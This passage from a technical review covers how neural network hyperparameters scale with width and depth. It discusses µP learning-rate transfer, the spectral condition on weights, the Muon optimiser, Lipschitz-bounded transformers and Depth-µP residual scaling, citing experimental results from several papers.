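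The simplest test used networks with two hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10 at widths from 256 to 8,192. Under SP, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over this range, and the rate that worked best for the narrowest network gave very poor results in the widest. Under µP, the best rate hardly changed with width.

The cleanest test with a transformer was German-to-English translation. The target network had 40 million parameters, and the small one had a quarter of its width. The same computing budget allowed 5 random combinations of settings on the large network or 64 on the small one. The researchers repeated each search 25 times and scored the translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The median score was 35.33 with transfer from the small network and 35.00 with direct tuning of the large one. Transfer was also more reliable. A quarter of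 the direct searches scored 33.62 or less, while a quarter of the transfer searches scored 35.27 or less. Copying settings between the same two sizes under SP made training diverge.

The larger demonstrations are more impressive but less well controlled:

- For BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, settings from a 13-million-parameter model gave a test loss of 1.683, against 1.731 with an established set of settings. The search cost about as much as training BERT-large once.
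- For a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, settings came from a model 168 times smaller, and the search cost 7 per cent of the full training run. The validation loss was 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings.

*Tensor Programs V* reports two flaws in its GPT-3 comparison. The rerun used a different form of attention by mistake and ran at lower numerical precision than the µP model. Some of the gain may also have come from searching hyperparameters more thoroughly than the original developers did. The result shows that transfer can produce a good large model with little tuning compute, but not how much of the gain came from µP.

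µP does not transfer everything. The best strength of regularisation, such as dropout, depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the network. Hayou also lists several later studies of language and image-generating models with mixed results, among them the work by Kosson and colleagues on weight decay.

Learning-rate transfer is useful only if the best learning rate stabilizes at a small width while the network keeps improving with width. If the small network already computed nearly the same function as the large one, there would be no reason to train the large one. *Tensor Programs V* found widths at which the best learning rate has stabilized and the network is still improving, but could not explain why they exist.

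### Why standard practice works better than predicted

Many wide networks trained under SP learn features and perform very well, even though the theory predicts that any learning rate will either make them blow up or stop them from learning features. Their best learning rates often fall like 1/√n, much more slowly than the predicted 1/n. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) investigates why.

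One of the two explanations they examined first was that updates stop lining up with the incoming features as training goes on, which would remove the aligned sum. They trained transformers of several widths for about 2,000 batches and compared the effect of each update with the largest effect its spectral norm would allow. The alignment often weakened over time, but by nearly the same amount at every width, so this could not explain a gap of √n.

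This seems to conflict with the finding by Kosson and colleagues that the advantage of updates over weights soon disappears. The disagreement may come partly from how alignment is measured. As training accumulates updates in many directions, a matrix can have large entries overall without a large spectral norm. Haas and colleagues warn that ratios based on entry size then understate alignment. Their runs were also short.

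The other explanation was that training can recover from a learning rate that is slightly too high. The loss rises at first, the network moves to a region where the loss curves less sharply, and training then settles. Haas and colleagues analysed this effect in a two-layer linear network with squared loss. Under SP, this recovery still required a learning rate of order 1/n.

They traced the blow-up to the loss function. In the three-matrix example at width 10,000, with a learning rate of 1/√n = 0.01, the first step changes each feature by about 1, as desired, but changes the output by about 100. With squared loss, κ is the output minus the target, so κ is now about 100. The next step is therefore a hundred times larger and changes the output by about 10,000, and training collapses.

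Classifiers and language models normally use cross-entropy loss instead. They convert their outputs into probabilities, and κ is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 0 or 1. However large the outputs become, κ stays between −1 and 1, so the next step is no larger than the first, even though the network has become far too confident.

Haas and colleagues proved that this creates an intermediate range of learning rates for SGD in networks with at least two hidden layers:

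| Learning rate under SP | Squared loss | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1/n or smaller | Stable, features change by 1/√n at most | Stable, features change by 1/√n at most |
| Order 1/√n | Training diverges | Outputs grow like √n, hidden features change by Θ(1) |
| Larger than order 1/√n | Training diverges | Training diverges |

Between 1/n and 1/√n, cross-entropy training stays stable, and the hidden features change more as the rate rises.

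Experiments support this account. Haas and colleagues trained plain networks up to width 16,384 on images and GPT-style transformers with up to 1.4 billion parameters on text. With SGD and cross-entropy loss, the largest stable learning rate fell like 1/√n in both, and the best rate usually followed it. In the plain networks, switching to squared loss made both rates fall like 1/n, which matches what Yang and Hu had seen with that loss. The account also predicts that the choice of loss matters less under µP, where outputs do not diverge. In eight-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, cross-entropy had a large advantage over squared loss under SP and a much smaller one under µP.

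Adam behaves differently because it ignores the size of the gradient. Under SP, a learning rate of order 1/n is enough for hidden features to change by Θ(1), although the outputs still diverge and the first layer barely learns. In experiments, the best rate for plain networks was indeed close to 1/n, but for transformers it fell only like 1/√n. When the researchers removed the trainable scale factors from layer normalisation, the scaling moved towards 1/n. Those scale factors behave like input weights, which do best with a rate that does not fall with width, so the single shared rate is a compromise.

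None of this contradicts the Dynamical Dichotomy, which covers only rules under which outputs stay bounded. But wide networks under SP can learn features with cross-entropy loss, contrary to the popular reading of the Dichotomy. The remaining argument against SP is that it trains its layers unevenly. At a learning rate of 1/√n, SGD changes the first layer's features by only about 1/n per step while the outputs grow like √n.

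One compromise combines SP's initial weights with µP's learning rates. Everett and colleagues recommended it in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) after extensive experiments with transformers. It differs from µP only in its larger initial output weights. Haas and colleagues found that these larger weights still make the outputs grow with width, and that on image data the best learning rate fell as networks widened. They recommend µP's learning rates over a single shared rate, but say the exact conditions for transfer remain poorly understood.

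### Growing depth along with width

The dichotomy also assumes that depth stays fixed. Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, studied a family of scaling rules indexed by a number s, with NTP at s = 0 and µP at s = 1. Feature learning depends on the ratio L/n^(1−s), where L is depth and n is width. At fixed depth, this ratio vanishes as width grows for every s below 1, which agrees with Yang and Hu. But if depth grows in proportion to n^(1−s), the ratio stays constant and the network keeps learning features.

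Under NTP, this means making the network deeper in proportion to its width. One drawback is that L/n also determines how much sensitivity varies from one random draw of the weights to the next. Another is that a network with 10 layers at width 100 would need 1,000 layers at width 10,000, whereas under µP it could stay at 10. For widths and depths in common use, Yaida's result makes the boundary between the two sides less absolute, but it doesn't make NTP a practical alternative.

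### A proof of learning-rate transfer

Yang and Hu's theorems show that µP has a well-behaved limit, which does not by itself prove that the best learning rate converges. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) proves this convergence for linear networks of any fixed depth, trained by gradient descent on squared loss. To simplify the argument, Hayou kept the input and output weights at their initial values and trained only the L hidden matrices.

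In a linear network, the output after any number of steps is a polynomial in the learning rate. After one step under µP, the coefficient of η^k shrinks at least as fast as n^(−(k−1)/2), so only the term proportional to η survives in a wide network. For a single training example with target y, the output becomes

f = ηLqy,

where q is the mean squared entry of the input. The loss is then a simple quadratic in η, and the best rate is 1/(Lq). At a finite width, the best rate differs from this by an amount of order 1/√n at most. The formula contains no n but it does contain L, so the best rate falls with depth even though it does not fall with width. Rules for growing depth have to deal with that separately.

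Later steps are harder to analyze because the higher powers of η no longer vanish. Hayou proved that, as width grows, the best learning rate after any fixed number of steps converges to a positive constant if the limiting loss has a single lowest point. He also proved that under SP the best learning rate after one step goes to zero. In simulations, it fell roughly like 1/n.

Hayou also states, without a detailed proof, that the best learning rate under NTP grows without limit as width increases. This appears to be a mistake. NTP's multipliers divide the effective learning rate of a hidden matrix by n, so in the three-matrix example a constant rate changes the output by ηκ, which is of order one. With one training example, the best rate for a single step therefore converges under NTP as well. A stable best learning rate does not prove that a network learns features, and a rate tuned at one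 width can transfer to another even when the wider network performs no better.

The proof leaves out nearly everything that makes practical networks difficult, so the evidence that its result holds for them is still experimental. Hayou used Adam to train ReLU networks with 3, 9 and 27 layers on artificial data. At each depth, the best learning rate under µP stabilized as width increased. In the nine-layer network, the range of nearly optimal rates had widened so much by step 100 that choosing a rate within an order of magnitude of the best was enough.

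## Does correct width scaling also limit sensitivity to the input?

µP controls how much a training step changes the features, and its derivation does not involve changes to the input. Even so, it limits input sensitivity in one respect. The usual upper bound on that sensitivity stays the same as a µP network widens, whereas under SP it grows like √n. The bound is usually far above the real value, though, and in a deep network it can be astronomically large under either rule.

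### The spectral condition

Call the number of inputs to a layer its fan-in and the number of outputs its fan-out. Yang, Simon and Bernstein require every weight matrix W and every update ΔW to satisfy

‖W‖ = Θ(√(fan-out/fan-in)) and ‖ΔW‖ = Θ(√(fan-out/fan-in)).

The square root appears because a vector with n entries of order one has length about √n. A layer must therefore turn a vector of length about √(fan-in) into one of length about √(fan-out). A square hidden matrix needs a spectral norm of order 1 to do this, and a layer that maps 10,000 units to a single output needs one of order 0.01.

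The proof that this produces feature learning starts with a deep linear network and one training step on one example. The features at layer l should have length Θ(√nₗ), where nₗ is the layer's width, and the step should change them by a vector of length Θ(√nₗ). Suppose both statements hold at layer l−1. Since no matrix stretches a vector by more than its spectral norm,

|hₗ| ≤ ‖Wₗ‖ |hₗ₋₁| = Θ(√(nₗ/nₗ₋₁) × √nₗ₋₁) = Θ(√nₗ).

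The change in the features is ΔW h + W Δh + ΔW Δh, where h is the feature vector of the layer below and Δh is its change. By the same argument, each term is at most of order √nₗ, so their sum is too.

The features or their changes could still be much too small, if the incoming vectors avoided the directions that the matrices stretch most. For random weights with standard deviation σ,

|Wh| ≈ σ√nₗ |h| and ‖W‖ ≈ σ(√nₗ + √nₗ₋₁).

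If the fan-out is at least as large as the fan-in, a typical vector is therefore stretched at least half as much as the most favourable one. For updates the match is exact. A step on one example gives ΔW = −ηghᵀ, which has spectral norm η|g||h|, and applying it to h gives a vector of length η|g||h|². So

|ΔW h| = ‖ΔW‖ |h| = Θ(√nₗ).

Unless the other two terms cancel this one, the total change has length Θ(√nₗ), and the same argument applies to the next layer. The output layer is an exception at initialization because its fan-out is small. Its random weights produce an output about √n times smaller than the bound allows, and training has to make up the difference.

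Extending the analysis to further training steps, nonlinear activations and larger batches requires an extra assumption for each, mainly that large terms do not cancel exactly and that the batch size stays fixed as width grows. Yang, Simon and Bernstein found that the assumptions about cancellation and activations held in tests on small networks.

### From spectral norms to µP

The standard deviation σ of each layer's initial weights comes from setting σ(√nₗ + √nₗ₋₁) equal to √(nₗ/nₗ₋₁). For a wide network with d inputs, hidden width n and one output, σ then has order 1/√d in the input layer, 1/√n in the hidden layers and 1/n in the output layer. Squaring these gives µP's initial variances.

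The learning rates follow from requiring each step to change the loss by order one. The update is proportional to the gradient, and both act mainly along a few directions, so the change in the loss is roughly ‖ΔW‖ times the spectral norm of the gradient. If ‖ΔW‖ is √(nₗ/nₗ₋₁), the gradient must have norm √(nₗ₋₁/nₗ), and the learning rate is the ratio of the two:

ηₗ = Θ(nₗ/nₗ₋₁).

This gives learning rates of n/d, 1 and 1/n for the three kinds of layer, which are µP's rates for SGD. Adam's updates to hidden weights have entries of size η, where η is the learning rate. An n × n matrix with such entries and only a few important directions has a spectral norm of order ηn, so η must be of order 1/n.

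Yang, Simon and Bernstein also proved a converse, that µP is the only stable abc-parametrisation to satisfy the condition throughout training. This holds for any fixed number of steps and almost any learning rate, once the network is wide enough.

Several earlier optimisers measured updates by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. For a hidden matrix of width 10,000, leaving out constant factors, the measures compare as follows:

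| | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Typical entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Update under µP | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |

Random weights stretch thousands of directions by similar amounts, while an update stretches only a few. The Frobenius norm adds up the stretching in every direction. Yang, Simon and Bernstein found that updates in networks of width 300 had fewer than ten effective directions, even when they came from large batches.

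Suppose a rule makes the Frobenius norm of each update 1 per cent of that of the weights. The update's spectral norm is then about 0.1 at width 100, 1 at width 10,000 and 10 at width 1,000,000, so the same percentage changes the features more as width grows. Setting the entries of the update to 1 per cent of the typical weight gives the same spectral norms and so has the same problem. Dividing the permitted Frobenius norm by √n fixes the first rule.

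To check the condition after training, Yang and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks of widths 16 to 4,096 on 200 images of aeroplanes and cars. Under µP, the relative change in the hidden matrix's spectral norm was about the same at every width, while under NTP it fell with width n like 1/√n. The theory covers only a few steps, but these networks trained for 10,000 steps, more than even the largest width.

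### What follows for the input

In a plain network whose activation function has slope at most 1, such as ReLU, the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on input sensitivity. With k outputs and hidden layers of width n, the spectral condition turns this bound into

‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖…‖W_L‖ = Θ(√(n/d) × 1 × … × 1 × √(k/n)) = Θ(√(k/d)).

The width cancels, even if the hidden layers have different widths, because each width appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This bound follows from the spectral condition but is not a theorem of Yang, Simon and Bernstein. It means that if every input value changes by order one, each output changes by at most order one, however wide the network is.

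Under SP, the output matrix starts with a spectral norm of about 1 instead of √(k/n), so the product is Θ(√(n/d)). For CIFAR-10 images (d = 3,072) and ten classes, with every constant set to 1, the bounds are:

| Width | Bound under µP | Bound under SP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.057 | 5.7 |

Before training, the typical sensitivity of an SP network does not depend on its width, as Hanin proved for ReLU networks, so the bound becomes looser as it grows with width. A µP network starts with output weights √n times smaller, so its sensitivity shrinks like 1/√n, and its bound is just as loose as the SP network's.

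Training can close the gap by aligning the output weights with the features. In the experiment above, their alignment rose from order 1/√n to order one under µP but stayed at order 1/√n under NTP. A wide SP network with a learning rate low enough for lazy training should behave like the NTP network, and its sensitivity need not grow. But with cross-entropy loss and a learning rate of order 1/√n, the outputs of an SP network grow like √n. If the difference between its outputs for two given images also grows like √n, the network's Lipschitz constant grows as fast as the bound allows.

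Depth is a bigger problem, because Θ notation omits a constant for every layer and these constants multiply. Over fifty layers at He initialisation, they contribute the factor of about 4 × 10²² calculated earlier, whatever the width. µP removes the factor of √n but does not reduce this one.

Training can also enlarge the constants. If a hidden matrix's norm starts at 2.8 and each step can add 0.01, then 1,000 steps could raise it to 12.8, and the bound over ten layers would grow by a factor of about 4 million. The theory permits this because it holds the number of steps fixed while the width grows. *Muown*, a 2026 paper on optimiser design, reports that spectral norms also drifted upwards in practice while a 500-million-parameter language model was training, even though the optimiser limited the spectral norm of every update.

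### Muon and the size of updates

That optimiser was Muon, a recent alternative to Adam. It starts from a running average of the gradients for one weight matrix and writes it as G = UΣVᵀ. Here Σ holds the singular values, and U and V hold the directions that go with them. Muon keeps the directions and sets every nonzero singular value to 1:

ΔW = −η UVᵀ.

The update's spectral norm is always η, regardless of the gradient's size. If G is the gradient, this update lowers the loss the most, to first order, among all updates with spectral norm at most η. Adam without averaging solves the same problem but limits the update's largest entry instead of its spectral norm. Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications.

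Muon with η multiplied by √(fan-out/fan-in) satisfies the half of the spectral condition that concerns updates at every step, without relying on an argument about alignment. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, call Muon "half-aligned" with µP because it does not constrain the weights themselves in a comparable way.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, supplies a partial answer. With decay strength λ, the rule is W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηUVᵀ, so

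new ‖W‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖ + η.

The right-hand side equals ‖W‖ when ‖W‖ = 1/λ, so a matrix that starts below this value cannot exceed it. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (Pethick, Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats Muon with weight decay as a method for minimising the loss under a fixed limit on the spectral norm.

The ball can be very large. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used λ = 0.0005, which caps each norm at about 2,000. The product of such caps over 18 layers is about 10⁵⁹. Yan and colleagues describe the cap as a structural property rather than a tight guarantee of robustness.

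Their experiments also suggest that limiting updates is not enough to make a network robust. They trained networks on images altered to fool them, a method called adversarial training, and measured the share of CIFAR-10 test images still classified correctly under every type of attack. SGD does not cap the spectral norm of its updates, yet an 18-layer residual network trained with it against two types of attack scored 40.4 per cent, compared with 39.3 with Muon and 36.5 with AdamW (Adam with weight decay). Muon did best on a wider network, but SGD did better on vision transformers and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images.

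Researchers disagree about whether the weights need their own constraint. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) argues that controlling the updates is enough to preserve µP's scaling, which avoids the overhead of normalising weights. *Muown* (2026) traces the upward drift to the lengths of the matrices' rows, where each row holds the weights that feed one unit. Freezing those lengths removed the systematic growth.

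Xie and colleagues go further and hold the spectral norm of every hidden matrix at c√(fan-out/fan-in) throughout training, with c around 2 working best. They choose each update so that it leaves the norm unchanged to first order, then rescale the matrix to remove the remaining error. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, their method reached AdamW's final loss in 19 per cent fewer steps, compared with 12 per cent fewer for Muon. Each step took 11 per cent longer than Muon's. The method's best learning rate also stayed stable from 70 million to 1.8 billion parameters, while Muon's drifted.

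These positions can be reconciled. If updates have the same norm at every width and training lasts the same number of steps, the weights' norms cannot grow with width, so µP's scaling still holds. The norms can still grow by a large constant factor, which may be enough to shift the best learning rate. Input sensitivity depends on these constant factors because they multiply across layers.

### Bounds on weights and bounds on inputs

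Some recent papers give Lipschitz bounds that do not depend on width, but these bounds can apply to changes in the weights rather than the input. The main theorem of Xu, Li and Lu (2026), in *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I*, bounds how much the loss can change when the weights change and the input stays fixed.

They measure a vector of n entries by

(average of |xᵢ|^p)^(1/p),

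which does not grow just because the vector has more entries. With p = 2 this is the root-mean-square (RMS) size. The norm of a matrix is then the largest factor by which it can increase the size of a vector. In RMS terms, the spectral condition says simply that every weight matrix and every update has a norm of order 1.

Xu and colleagues proved that if every layer's norm is at most C, the loss changes by at most M times the change in the weights, where M depends on depth but not on width. For an activation function with slope at most 1, the M in their proof contains a factor of about (2C)^L, where L is the number of layers. With ten layers and C = 2, this factor is roughly a million.

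The same assumption also bounds sensitivity to the input, although Yang and colleagues did not set out to prove this. Each layer's norm is at most C, so the product of the norms over L layers is at most C^L. Sensitivity to the input is related to sensitivity to the weights because changing the first layer's weights changes the input to the second layer, and the later layers pass that change on as they would any other.

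The theory also identifies a possible weakness in Muon. A learning rate is safe only if the gradient does not change too quickly as the weights move, and under the norm that corresponds to Muon, this rate of change can grow like √n in the worst case. This can happen because a vector of RMS size 1 can have a single nonzero entry of size √n, and second-order effects square the entries, giving a vector of RMS size √n. Xu and colleagues propose normalising each row of the update separately, which avoids the growth. The best learning rate for their method stayed nearly the same across widths in GPT-2 and LLaMA language models, but this work does not measure input sensitivity.

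### Transformers with enforced Lipschitz constants

A small Lipschitz constant is useful because it can guarantee that a classifier is robust. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain, if the highest score exceeds the second highest by m and the Lipschitz constant is at most C, then no change to the input shorter than

m / (√2 C)

can alter the predicted class. For a network trained in the ordinary way, the product of the layers' norms makes C so large that the guarantee is useless. A sharper estimate of C helps only so far, because ordinary training does nothing to keep the decision boundary away from the data. The alternative is to limit C during training.

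Ordinary transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant for width scaling to limit. If attention covers two positions whose keys and values are s and −s, a query q gives the output s·tanh(sq). Its slope at q = 0 is s², which grows without bound as the inputs get larger. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes a similar problem with layer normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation that can approach zero.

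Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the architecture in several ways:

- They removed layer normalisation.
- They divided attention logits by d instead of √d, as µP does. With inputs of RMS size at most 1, attention then has a bounded slope.
- They replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, (1 − 1/N)x + (1/N)·block(x), where N is the number of layers. An ordinary sum can double a small change at every layer even if no block amplifies it. The average cannot.
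- After every training step, they reduced any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen cap.

They measured norms in RMS terms, so the cap is the constant that the spectral condition leaves open. The largest models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text from the internet:

| Model | Cap on each norm | Lipschitz bound | Tokens predicted correctly | Largest activation |
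|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | None | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Constrained, four times the training text | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

Constraining the model enough to get a meaningful bound reduced accuracy by nearly half, while the constrained model that matched the baseline had a bound too large to be useful. With a cap of 16, the two matrices in one feed-forward block can together multiply a change by up to 256 before the averaging. All three constrained models keep their weights within the spectral condition's limit, so the condition allows a bound of 10 as well as one of 10²⁶⁴.

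The last model is surely far less sensitive than its bound of 10²⁶⁴ allows. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, about a thousandth of the baseline's. This indicates that the model operates far from the worst case, but small activations do not establish a small Lipschitz constant. The caps had a clearer benefit for training, since the constrained models trained stably without layer normalisation, while the same architecture without caps diverged.

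Smaller networks lost much less performance. A three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and reached a loss of 1.29, against 1.47 for a larger published baseline, though the baseline used a different optimiser and may have been poorly tuned. On CIFAR-10, Newhouse and colleagues compared two plain networks that both classified about 45 per cent of images correctly. The network trained with Muon and capped norms had a bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. When they altered the images to cause errors, the Muon-trained network's accuracy fell more slowly.

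The optimiser seems to matter. Across 1,600 plain networks and 800 small transformers, Muon consistently reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW. Newhouse and colleagues suspect this is because Muon's updates have a fixed size, which turns weight decay into a strict cap on the size of the weights. Weight decay gives no such guarantee with AdamW, because the spectral norm of its updates can vary.

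Later work has mostly pursued the two goals separately. Xie and colleagues held weight norms fixed in much larger models, including one with 200 layers, but they kept normalisation layers and reported the size of activations rather than a bound on input sensitivity. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) presents an architecture that does have such a bound. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 with respect to the query, for any fixed context of any length, and finite with respect to the context. That is a stronger guarantee than a cap on weights can give an ordinary transformer, but the paper's results cover which functions such a network can approximate, not how much accuracy it would lose on internet text.

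## How should a residual network be scaled as it gets deeper?

µP has no rule for depth, and the best learning rate in Hayou's linear networks still fell as they got deeper. In *Tensor Programs VI*, Yang and colleagues extend µP to residual networks of growing depth in which each block contains a single weight matrix. Their rule, Depth-µP, multiplies each block's output by a constant divided by √L and makes the weight updates smaller by the same factor of √L.

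They reach it by studying a whole family of rules. Each block computes

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + a L^(−α) φ(Wₗhₗ₋₁),

where a is a constant and the exponent α sets how fast the block multiplier shrinks with depth. A second exponent, γ, sets the size of the updates. One training step changes the entries of Wₗ by about L^(−γ)/n, and since n aligned terms add up, each entry of Wₗhₗ₋₁ changes by about L^(−γ). Everything that depends on width follows µP. Yang and colleagues take the width to infinity first and the depth second, which suits networks that are much wider than they are deep, including most language models.

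### Two sums to balance

Before training, each of the L blocks changes every feature by about L^(−α). The blocks' weights are independent, so these changes have random signs and their sum is about √L × L^(−α), which is Θ(1) when α = 1/2.

After a training step, each block's weight change adds a further term of size L^(−α) × L^(−γ) to the features. In a deep network the backward signal hardly changes from one block to the next, so neighbouring blocks get similar updates and their terms point in similar directions. The L terms therefore sum to about L × L^(−α−γ), which is Θ(1) when α + γ = 1.

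With 100 blocks and α = γ = 1/2, leaving out constant factors, the two sums are:

| Source | From one block | Growth over 100 blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.1 | 10 times (random signs) | 1 |
| Weight updates | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 100 times (aligned) | 1 |

With 10,000 blocks, the contributions from one block shrink to 0.01 and 0.0001, and both totals are still 1.

The blocks' effects also multiply together, but this contributes only a constant factor. In a residual chain with one unit per layer, each block multiplies the signal by 1 + w/√L, where w is a random weight. If a training step adds c/L to each of these factors, it multiplies the output by about e^c, whether the chain has 50 blocks or 5,000. But in the plain chain at the start of this report, the effect of a step compounded with depth.

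Yang and colleagues argue that training does not make the blocks' weights alike in practice, because the weights start out independent and the updates are too small. A multiplier of 1/L would be safer than 1/√L in the extreme case they consider, where every block has the same matrix W. With 100 blocks, a multiplier of 1/√L = 0.1 would stretch the features by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, along a direction that W leaves unchanged, whereas 1/L = 0.01 would stretch them by only about 2.7.

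*Loop-μP* (2026), however, studies transformers that reuse the same weights by running the same blocks repeatedly. Sharing weights aligns the contributions of successive loops from the start, so the multiplier has to shrink in proportion to one over the number of loops instead of one over its square root.

### Every choice of exponents

The two sums determine most of the classification. In the table, the examples are for 100 blocks and again leave out constant factors:

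| Exponents | Very deep network | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α < 1/2 | Features explode before training | At α = 1/4, their squared size grows about 14,000-fold |
| α ≥ 1/2, α + γ < 1 | A training step changes features without limit | At (1/2, 0), features change by 10 |
| α ≥ 1/2, α + γ > 1 | Trivial: training has no effect | At (1/2, 1), features change by 0.1 |
| α + γ = 1, α > 1 | Unfaithful: inputs to φ explode during training | At (3/2, −1/2), they change by 10 |
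| α + γ = 1, 1/2 < α ≤ 1 | Redundant: neighbouring layers do nearly the same thing | At (1, 0), features change by 1 |
| α = γ = 1/2 | Depth-µP | Features change by 1 |

A rule is faithful if the inputs to the activation function stay of order one. When α is above 1, γ must be negative to keep α + γ = 1, so the weight updates grow with depth. The tiny multiplier keeps these updates from making the running sum too large, but the inputs to the activation function inside the block still grow, so the rule is not faithful.

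Yang and colleagues found that larger initial contributions do not limit how much the updates can change the features. Setting α = 1/2 makes the initial contributions as large as they can be without exploding, and the updates' total effect on the features can still be as large as stability allows.

The learning rate that produces an update of the right size depends on the training algorithm. With SGD, the gradient of Wₗ already contains a factor of 1/√L from the multiplier, so the rate can stay constant. Adam removes that factor when it rescales the gradient, so the rate itself has to shrink:

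| | Block multiplier | Learning rate for block weights |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | 1 | Tuned again at each depth |
| Depth-µP with SGD | a/√L | η |
| Depth-µP with Adam | a/√L | η/√L |

To use these rules, one tunes a and η on a shallow network, then replaces L with the ratio of the new depth to the old. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with 8 blocks, the best multiplier was 2 and the best Adam learning rate was 0.001. A network of 128 blocks is 16 times deeper, so its multiplier is 0.5 and its learning rate is 0.00025.

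The input and output layers need no such adjustment, because a deeper network still has only one of each. Pot and colleagues explicitly require the weights of each residual block to contribute order 1/L to the movement of features, and each layer outside the blocks to contribute a constant amount.

### Feature diversity

Every α from 1/2 to 1 provides both stability and feature learning if γ = 1 − α, so these two criteria do not single out α = 1/2. Yang and colleagues choose among these scalings by how much the features change from one part of the network to another.

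Take two layers separated by a small fraction ε of the network's depth. There are εL blocks between them. Under Depth-µP, the initial weights of these blocks change the features by

√(εL) × 1/√L = √ε,

and the weight updates change them by εL × 1/L = ε. For small ε, √ε is much the larger. With a bigger α, the random part becomes √ε × L^(1/2−α), which vanishes as the network deepens, and only the ε from the updates remains.

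For layers 1 per cent of the depth apart in a network of 10,000 blocks, the sizes are:

| Multiplier | From initial weights | From updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√L | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1/L | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The feature diversity exponent κ measures this difference. It is the largest number for which the features of the two layers differ by at least order ε^(1−κ). Depth-µP has κ = 1/2, and the rules with α between 1/2 and 1 have κ = 0. In the limit, the features under those rules follow a smooth curve from layer to layer, as in an ordinary differential equation, and the initial randomness of the blocks has no effect. Yang and colleagues call this redundant because neighbouring blocks have separate weights but do nearly the same thing. Under Depth-µP, the features follow a jagged path, like that of a particle in Brownian motion.

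Depth-µP gains diversity but makes each block nearly linear in its own weight changes, which resembles lazy training. A training step changes a block's pre-activations by only about 1/√L, and the activation function is almost a straight line over such a small change. The network as a whole is not lazy, because these small changes add up to order one in the running sum, so later blocks respond to features that have moved. The near-linearity does little harm when each block has one matrix. At α = 1, the change in a block's pre-activations is as large as their initial size, so the block responds nonlinearly to changes in its own weights.

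### The activation function and its position

The blocks' random contributions cancel only if they average zero, but ReLU outputs are never negative, so every block would push the features upwards. For inputs of typical size 1, the average ReLU output is about 0.4. At a multiplier of 1/√L, 100 blocks would add about 4 to each feature and 10,000 blocks about 40. The actual growth would be larger, because larger features produce larger block outputs. A multiplier of 1/L would prevent this but would sacrifice diversity. Yang and colleagues instead subtract the average over units from each block's output before adding it to the running sum.

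An odd function such as tanh needs no subtraction, since its outputs already average about zero. But it does badly on another kind of diversity, that of the weight updates across blocks. The gradient of Wₗ is the backward signal at the pre-activations multiplied by the incoming features. Neighbouring blocks have similar incoming features and receive similar backward signals from the running sum, so their gradients are similar unless the activation function makes them differ.

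It can do so when it comes after the weights, as in φ(Wh). The backward signal is then multiplied, unit by unit, by the slope φ′ at that block's own pre-activations, which are nearly independent of those in other blocks. If everything else about two neighbouring blocks were identical, the cosine of the angle between their gradients would be:

| Block | Slope at each unit | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Always 1 | 1 |
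| ReLU after the weights | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| Absolute value after the weights | −1 or 1 | 0 |

The absolute value function |u| therefore gives the most varied updates. These updates still move the features in a common direction, because the slope, which is either −1 or 1, multiplies the signal again on the next forward pass, and its square is 1 in both cases. In experiments on CIFAR-10, replacing ReLU with the absolute value greatly improved the training loss of deep networks. Yang and colleagues expect other even functions to work too.

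If the activation function comes before the weights, as in Wφ(h), the backward signal at the weights isn't multiplied by a slope specific to each block, and neighbouring blocks get nearly the same update. In Yang and colleagues' ReLU networks with this design, the best learning rate still transferred across depth, but adding layers beyond 8 didn't improve the results, even with the best learning rate and multiplier at each depth. The training loss was also much worse than with ReLU after the weights.

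Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, prefer to apply the activation function first. They note that modern architectures commonly use this order and that it keeps the features stable without mean subtraction. Their networks of width 128, trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD, improved with depth on both training and test data. Yang and colleagues used Adam and searched for the best settings at each depth, so the two experiments do not test quite the same thing. Depth may fail to help only in some training setups.

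### Tests on CIFAR-10

The main experiments used residual networks of width 256 with 8 to 1,024 blocks. Yang and colleagues trained them with Adam for 50 passes through the data, in batches of 64, and kept the input and output layers fixed. They compared four rules:

| α, γ | Best learning-rate constant η | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 (Depth-µP) | Drifts slightly at first, then stays near 0.001 from 64 blocks on | Improves consistently with depth |
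| 1/2, 0 (multiplier only) | Shifts significantly | Not singled out |
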